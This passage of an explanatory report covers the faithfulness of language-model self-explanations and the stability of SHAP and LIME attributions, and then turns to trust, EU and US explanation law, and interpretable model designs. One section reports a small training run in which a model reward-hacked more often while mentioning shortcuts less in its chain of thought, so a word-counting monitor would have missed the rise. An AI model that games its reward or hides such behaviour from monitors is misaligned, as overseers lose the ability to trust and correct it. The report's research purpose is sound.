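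A self-explanation also has a weaker connection to the model's computation than gradients or SHAP scores, which software calculates from the model's weights or outputs by a fixed formula. A language model writes a self-explanation the way it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a token that fits the text so far. If the explanation comes after the answer, the model can use the question and answer to produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason affected the answer. It could also produce a plausible reason for an answer that a person had given.

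Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but it can leave out other influences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

Researchers test self-explanations by asking the model for its reasons again, changing a detail of the question, or checking whether readers can use the explanation to predict the model's other answers.

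### Asking for the reasons again

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same answer can get a different explanation each time. Comparing the texts directly is not very informative, because two different reasons may both be true. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, instead compared the parts of the question that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation:

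1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Score how much each word of the question contributed to the probability of that answer, using either LIME or a version of integrated gradients.
3. Sample five explanations of the answer, and score the words of the question again for each explanation.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores.

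An explanation $y$ contains many tokens, so step 3 uses the log-probability of the whole text given the question $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. The study covers about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. In one question the model chose "windy", mainly because of words such as "sails". An explanation about wind filling the sails had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer, while one that dwelt on calm seas had a correlation of 0.08.

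These are the average results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, on a set of common-sense questions called ECQA:

| Scoring method | Worst of five explanations | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Some of the spread in the LIME row probably comes from LIME itself, whose scores vary even when the text stays the same. Integrated gradients makes no random draws, so its spread, from 0.34 to 0.49, must come from the explanations. The mean LIME correlation was nearly the same for correct answers (0.186) as for wrong ones (0.182).

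However, LIME and integrated gradients did not agree on which explanation matched the answer best. Across 10,880 questions, they picked the same explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Random choices would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Either the two methods measure unrelated kinds of influence, or at least one of the rankings is mostly noise.

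This limits what training for consistency can achieve. Admoni and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair consisted of the explanations with the highest and lowest correlations for one answer. With LIME on ECQA, the mean correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and the worst of five from 0.05 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. The paper reports the rise in the worst score as 57%, but that score started very low. Training only on the best explanations lowered the mean to 0.11.

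The gains carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to other scoring methods. A model trained to score as more consistent by LIME did not generally score as more consistent by integrated gradients. The training therefore improved one measurement, but there is little evidence that it made the explanations more faithful.

Testers can also reword the question. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies this idea to statements about a model's own state, such as "I'm uncertain". These statements changed with the framing even though the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change a model's output and that asking for an explanation can make its answers worse. Testers should therefore first check that rewording the question hasn't changed the answer, since a different answer may need a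 different explanation.

### Changing a detail that decides the answer

If adding a detail to a question changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention that detail. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. To exam questions they added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". To accounts of personal disputes from Reddit they added the user's own opinion about who was in the wrong. The test then went as follows:

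1. Sample ten answers with the cue and ten without it.
2. Count the cue as decisive if it made the suggested answer at least 50 percentage points more common, and as irrelevant if it changed the rate by at most 15 points.
3. Show the model one of its answers that matched the cue and ask why it gave that answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the explanation attributes the answer to the cue.

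The researchers also trained both models on an AI investigator's explanations of other behaviours, which the investigator had written after experimenting with the prompts. The table shows how often the explanations gave the cue as the cause.

| Model | Questions | Cue decisive | Cue irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | Disputes | 1% | 1% |
| 8B, before training | Exams | 9% | 1% |
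| 8B, after training | Disputes | 84% | 82% |
| 8B, after training | Exams | 59% | 58% |
| 397B, before training | Disputes | 0% | 0% |
| 397B, before training | Exams | 38% | 3% |
| 397B, after training | Disputes | 61% | 31% |
| 397B, after training | Exams | 70% | 29% |

Before training, neither model's explanations acknowledged the influence of the user's opinion. After training, the smaller model's explanations attributed its answer to the cue almost as often when the cue was irrelevant as when it was decisive. A test with only decisive cues would have shown an improvement from 1% to 84%, although the model had just learned to attribute its answers to cues. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases on disputes, but its explanations still attributed the answer to an irrelevant cue about 30% of the time.

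Planted cues can test a model's explanations only if they influence its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cues do this less often as models improve, so the test finds fewer failures even if explanations are no more faithful.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also searched for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the smaller Qwen model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses (13%). Random picking would give about the same rate (two in 14, or 14%), so popularity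 seems to have had little effect on the choice. This hand-picked example does not show how often such explanations are wrong.

In a variant of the test, the model suggests the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the proposed edit flips the model's prediction and how small the edit is. Size matters because rewriting the whole input could flip the prediction without revealing what the original prediction depended on.

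### Training that changed the words but not the behaviour

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch misbehaviour. If they penalize a model for writing about misbehaviour, it may stop writing about it but continue to misbehave. Google has measured this for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training process had access to the model's reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have wrongly thought the model was improving. The share of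 shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have found most of the shortcuts, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown them falling when they were rising. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in discussion, though it is only one small run.

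### Predicting the model's next answer

The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from tests of whether they help a reader predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

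An explanation can help users predict a model's behavior even if the rule it describes isn't sensible. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it would tell users exactly when to expect a refusal. *Self-CTRL* also suggests using readers' predictions as a training goal. This goal depends on what the model does as well as what it writes, unlike a penalty on wording.

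Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 18 models that included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, acting as readers, then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

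$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the readers' accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Gains fell short of 100% partly because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. A reader who always predicted the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one of Google's Gemma models. The actual gains were about 35% for both.

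Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for self-explanations. The difference was consistent across families, and they conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the original's computation still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction when they trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour. An explanation may help mainly by giving the reader a sensible rule that fits the answer.

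Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who relied on that principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

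Self-explanations were less useful for the unexpected behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected. Explanations from the untrained models did not help any of five readers predict how editing the prompt would change the behaviour. Explanations from the trained models helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did not help a strong reader either. These results probably differ from those of Mayne and colleagues partly because the questions in Mayne's study reuse the same few input features, so a rule stated for one patient often applies to the next. A strange mistake in a long conversation may instead depend on a single phrase that the explanation doesn't mention.

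### Human readers

Language models may also make better use of explanations than people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance.

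A larger version of the test used explanations from three models. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points when a weaker language model acted as the reader and 15 points when a stronger one did. These readers could apparently decline to guess, so some of the increase may come from their answering more often.

Participants' comments indicate that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were little help when the next question changed a condition they had not covered. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The same could happen with the bank's model if its explanation cited one applicant's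 debt and people assumed that it would reject the next applicant with high debt too.

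## What unpredictable explanations mean for trust

Suppose the refused applicant asks the bank twice why it turned her down, and the two letters give different main reasons. She would probably stop believing the letters, and perhaps the model too. The reasoning behind that reaction goes roughly like this:

1. People should rely on an explanation only if it describes what the model does.
2. Explanations often change when nothing relevant has changed.
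3. If two explanations of one prediction conflict, at least one of them is wrong.
4. The person reading them cannot tell which.
5. She should therefore trust neither the explanations nor the model.

### Where the argument holds

Explanations sometimes change without good reason. On one credit dataset, repeated runs of SHAP ranked different features first for most of the people tested.

A conflict between two explanations proves an error only if both measure the same thing about the same model and input. One explanation might show how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, and another might show each input's share of the output. The two can rank debt and missed payments in opposite orders and both be correct. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) add in *Why do explanations fail?* that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between similar cases, and a faithful explanation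 then has to change too. They conclude that instability is sometimes a failure and sometimes a property the user wants.

The applicant usually can't tell which letter is wrong, but the bank often can. It can draw more samples, compute exact Shapley values if the model allows it, or change the debt figure and run the model again. Many data scientists instead choose between conflicting explanations by habit or intuition.

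The weakest inference is that a model is untrustworthy because its explanations are unpredictable. A bank can measure how often its model is wrong about past loans without explaining any predictions, and noise in the explanation software doesn't affect that error rate. Yet Bove and colleagues cite studies in which conflicting explanations lowered users' trust in the whole system, and others in which users could interpret instability as proof of unfairness. Such users are sometimes right. If two applicants with nearly identical finances get different reasons because the model really treats them differently, the explanations accurately reflect the model's erratic behavior.

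### How much a repeated explanation proves

An explanation is evidence for a reason only if it would probably have come out differently without that reason. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{the reason is real})}{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{the reason is not real})}$$

Suppose the bank wants to know whether debt or missed payments has the larger SHAP score. It considers the two possible orders equally likely and knows that the scores differ by 0.02. With the sampling noise assumed in the earlier example, a single run has a 76% chance of showing the correct order. If a run puts debt first, the odds that debt has the larger score are therefore about 3 to 1. If a second run with new random draws also puts debt first, the odds rise to about 10 to 1, so the spread of several runs is worth reporting. A second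 run with the same seed leaves the odds at 3 to 1 because it repeats the first result.

Repeating the explanation can make the bank more certain of the SHAP scores, but not of whether those scores reveal what it wants to know. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the methods highlighted the watermark almost as strongly in networks that did not rely on it as in networks that did. The ratio in the formula was close to 1, so even a thousand identical maps would hardly have changed the odds. The ratio is also 1 for a method that names features at random. An explanation needs some repeatability to count as evidence, but its strength as evidence depends equally on responsiveness.

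### When agreement between methods counts

Suppose two explanation methods each correctly identify the more important of two features 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. That figure falls to 75% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 70%, no better than either method alone, if they always make the same mistakes.

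Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria for deciding when agreement deserves trust. Each method must first pass a test on its own. Let $s$ be the distance between two cases, each made up of an input and the model's output, and let $t$ be the distance between the method's explanations of them. The method passes if

$$s < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; t < \delta$$

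$$s > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; t > \delta'$$

where $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $\varepsilon'$ and $\delta'$ are tolerances. Similar cases must get similar explanations, and clearly different cases must get different ones. A matching pair of conditions applies to models. The methods that pass must then agree with each other about the same case, and must not agree when one explains one case and the other explains a very different one. This last condition rules out blind agreement, such as that between two edge detectors. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since different cases can have the same explanation, and they leave all the tolerances to be set for each application.

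Schuster and Boge also hold that explanations failing these criteria cannot be reliable, which is too strict. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of two risks, the plain gradient fails the first condition even though it describes the model correctly. The condition for similar models is also too strict. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing models mainly by their output distributions. The earlier loan models A and B would then count as similar, but a faithful method has to explain them differently. They mention measures that also take architecture into account, but A and B have the same architecture.

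The criteria are more useful for showing when agreement between methods proves little. Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all use the model's slopes. Adding an irrelevant function to every raw score of a classifier can distort all four methods' explanations of those scores. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw separate samples, so their sampling errors can be independent, but both query the model on altered inputs that may be unlike any real case. If the model behaves oddly on such inputs, both will be wrong in related ways.

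A gradient method and a sampling method have less computation in common, so their agreement could be stronger evidence. However, Schuster and Boge also require the methods to have the same explanatory goal, and these two often have different goals. One may calculate slopes, while the other calculates each feature's share of the prediction. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP can have the same goal, but they would agree even if Shapley values were the wrong quantity for the user's purpose. Changing an input, such as lowering the debt figure, and rerunning the model is usually a better check than using a second attribution method.

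Schuster and Boge acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual. The experiments they cite show methods failing the criteria, but nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

### What each use needs

An engineer looking for faults can tolerate some noise. If a method highlights every watermark, she loses only the time it takes to test the false leads. She mainly needs responsiveness, because if the method misses a shortcut, she may release a faulty model. An explanation with nothing suspicious in it is therefore not proof that the model is sound.

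A **refused applicant** needs advice on what to change that will still work when she reapplies, but the bank may have retrained its model by then. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.50. Model A gives her 0.35, with both debt and missed payments at 1. Cutting her debt from 1 to 0.25 would raise the probability to exactly 0.50. That advice is correct for model A, but if the bank has since switched to model B, the same cut brings her only to about 0.39, and the bank refuses her again. Agreement between retrained models therefore matters for this use, and a low score on Thackshanaramana's reliability measure could be a warning. The bank could also protect her by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the explanation method did not improve.

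An auditor checking for discrimination needs a method that responds when a model relies on sex or ethnicity, even indirectly. She also needs to fix the method, settings and seed before seeing any results, because the company under audit has an interest in which explanation she sees. People can also deliberately shape explanations to mislead. Even an explanation that nobody has manipulated can leave sex off its list of important features while the model uses "husband" and "wife" from another column. Changing an applicant's recorded sex and rerunning the model would miss this indirect use. Comparing approval rates for men and women would detect its effect, but would not separate it from the effect of legitimate differences in their finances.

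A clinician reading a heat map of an X-ray must decide whether to accept the network's prediction. The map should highlight the same region after ordinary changes in contrast, and a different one if the network relies on something irrelevant, such as a label on the film. A map that is stable but unresponsive could make a wrong prediction more convincing. Schuster and Boge suggest that people deciding whether to trust a prediction generally want a simpler explanation than researchers who study a medical model to find signs of disease. But a simpler explanation can leave out what the clinician needs to see. Grad-CAM's coarse maps, for example, were very stable but not always responsive.

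### A test with 46 people

All these uses require a person to learn something about the model from the explanation. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LIME and SHAP help people predict what a model will do. The paper calls this property of an explanation "predictability", but in this report the word describes how the method itself behaves.

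The 46 participants all had experience with machine learning or data science, but 34 had never used an explanation method. Jalali and colleagues assigned 24 participants to LIME and 22 to SHAP. The model was a small neural network that used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high priced, with 93% accuracy. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes, because people in a trial run had relied on their own beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanation.

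In the prediction task, participants studied explanations for three homes, one from each price class. They then predicted how the model would classify two new homes, both of which it had misclassified. After seeing more explanations, of misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, they predicted again how the model would classify the same two homes.

| Correct predictions of the model's output | LIME | SHAP |
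|---|---|---|
| After the first explanations | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| After the additional explanations | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Guessing at random among the three classes would be right 33% of the time, so the first explanations helped very little, if at all. Part of the reason is that 14 of the 92 answers were "I do not know". The two homes were also unusually hard, because anyone who judged their prices correctly would have been wrong about the model.

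The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret. Jalali and colleagues attribute it to the additional explanations, but participants had also already tried the same questions once. The new examples also came with labels, and one participant reported always comparing the test home with the labelled homes. No group worked without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from LIME or SHAP.

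Inconsistent presentation confused people even when the scores may have been correct. LIME gave different ranges for the same feature in two low-price homes. SHAP's plots changed scale from home to home, so a tiny contribution could appear as a long bar. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. When asked which of two earlier cases was harder, 15 of 20 people named the first, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second correctly. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, consistent ranges, and examples from both sides of the model's decision boundary.

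Hong and Roth likewise found that GPT-4's self-explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Neither study is large, and neither tested people making decisions in their own jobs.

### What the law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

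Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dispute over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, gives them a right to an explanation. The explanation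 must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

The ruling's phrase "actually applied" amounts to a requirement that explanations be faithful, though they need not be the same on every run. The agency also had to explain why the result it gave the woman differed from the one that led to the refusal. An applicant with two contradictory letters might therefore argue that at least one breaches the GDPR. That argument would be strong if the letters came from two noisy runs of SHAP, but weak if one reported slopes and the other shares.

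Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organization using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect.

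Article 86's start date is unclear. *Article 113* of the amended Act sets the general date of application as 2 August 2026, and the postponements do not mention Article 86. On that wording, the right to an explanation is already in force. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, the date the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives for that annex's high-risk rules. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

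Article 86 does not mention consistency either. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial legal database, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A list of reasons that changes from one request to the next would be a poor basis, but this is an inference from the text, not an established rule.

Chung and colleagues quote an American rule, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, that requires lenders to state the specific "principal reason(s)" for refusing credit. To comply, a lender has to know which reasons were the main ones, which a single noisy run of SHAP may not show. Chung and colleagues warn that legal duties can become a mere formality if they don't account for such limits.

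### Explaining a model or designing it to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Schuster and Boge recount that she showed almost the same saliency map for two radically different predictions. Chung and colleagues argue that if an explanation were complete, people could use it as the model. A short scoring rule for loans also avoids sampling noise, because the calculation itself gives the reasons for a decision.

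Evidence that interpretable models are much less accurate on important tasks would count against this position. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, logistic regression was on average about three percentage points less accurate than the tree models. That gap may be acceptable for many loans, and other interpretable models might narrow it. Retraining can also change the reasons for an interpretable model's decisions, which is a bigger difficulty. Models A and B are both simple enough for anyone to check, but the main reasons for their decisions differ.

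A more permissive view keeps opaque models and treats their explanations as hypotheses to test. Schuster and Boge note that SHAP can sometimes identify possible causes that experiments then confirm. Anyone could likewise check whether the newsgroup classifier relies on message headers by removing them. On this view, explanations can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having, provided that someone tests them before acting on them. There is some support for this from Spieker and colleagues, who found that SHAP usually separates a model's most important feature from its least important one.

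A controlled trial could refute this view. Researchers could plant faults in several models and give two groups of engineers the same time and number of queries to find them, but give explanations to only one group. If that group found no more faults than the other, the explanations would be useless even as hypotheses. The view is also of little help to someone who can't test the model, such as the refused applicant.

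A third approach is to **make the explanation part of the model's design**, which might extend Rudin's idea to tasks too complex for a short formula. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. One of them, Julius Adebayo, led the weight-randomization tests of saliency maps. The model computes its raw score for each possible output token $y$ as a sum:

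$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of a concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the company built by labelling text before training. Since the model adds up these contributions to get its score, calculating them requires no sampling or approximation. Training also hides random words, so the model has learned to handle missing ones. This makes scoring a word by hiding it less likely to produce the strange inputs that can distort LIME and SHAP explanations.

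Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for such a model, and failing any of them would be evidence against their approach:

- The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- The scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- The interventions resemble changes that the model met in training.
- Each concept's label accurately describes what the concept encodes.
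- The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

The condition on labels may be the hardest to meet. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be numerically exact, but the label would mislead an auditor. They also say that their guarantee covers particular questions and not the whole model, so a user can see how much "sports" contributed but not how the network decided that the text was about sports. Scores for single words are also limited because the separate effects of removing two words need not add up to the effect of removing both, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features.

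Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow. If the loss grew in much larger models, the case for this design would be weaker.

They also argue that fixing the list of concepts in advance deals with the problem of retrained models giving different explanations. It solves part of the problem, because two training runs will at least use the same vocabulary, unlike two sparse autoencoders with different seeds. But models A and B use the same two named features and still give different reasons. Training Steerling-8B several times and comparing the concept contributions for the same output would test the claim directly. If the contributions varied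 as much as SHAP scores do between retrained networks, each explanation could be exact for its own model and still change with the next training run.
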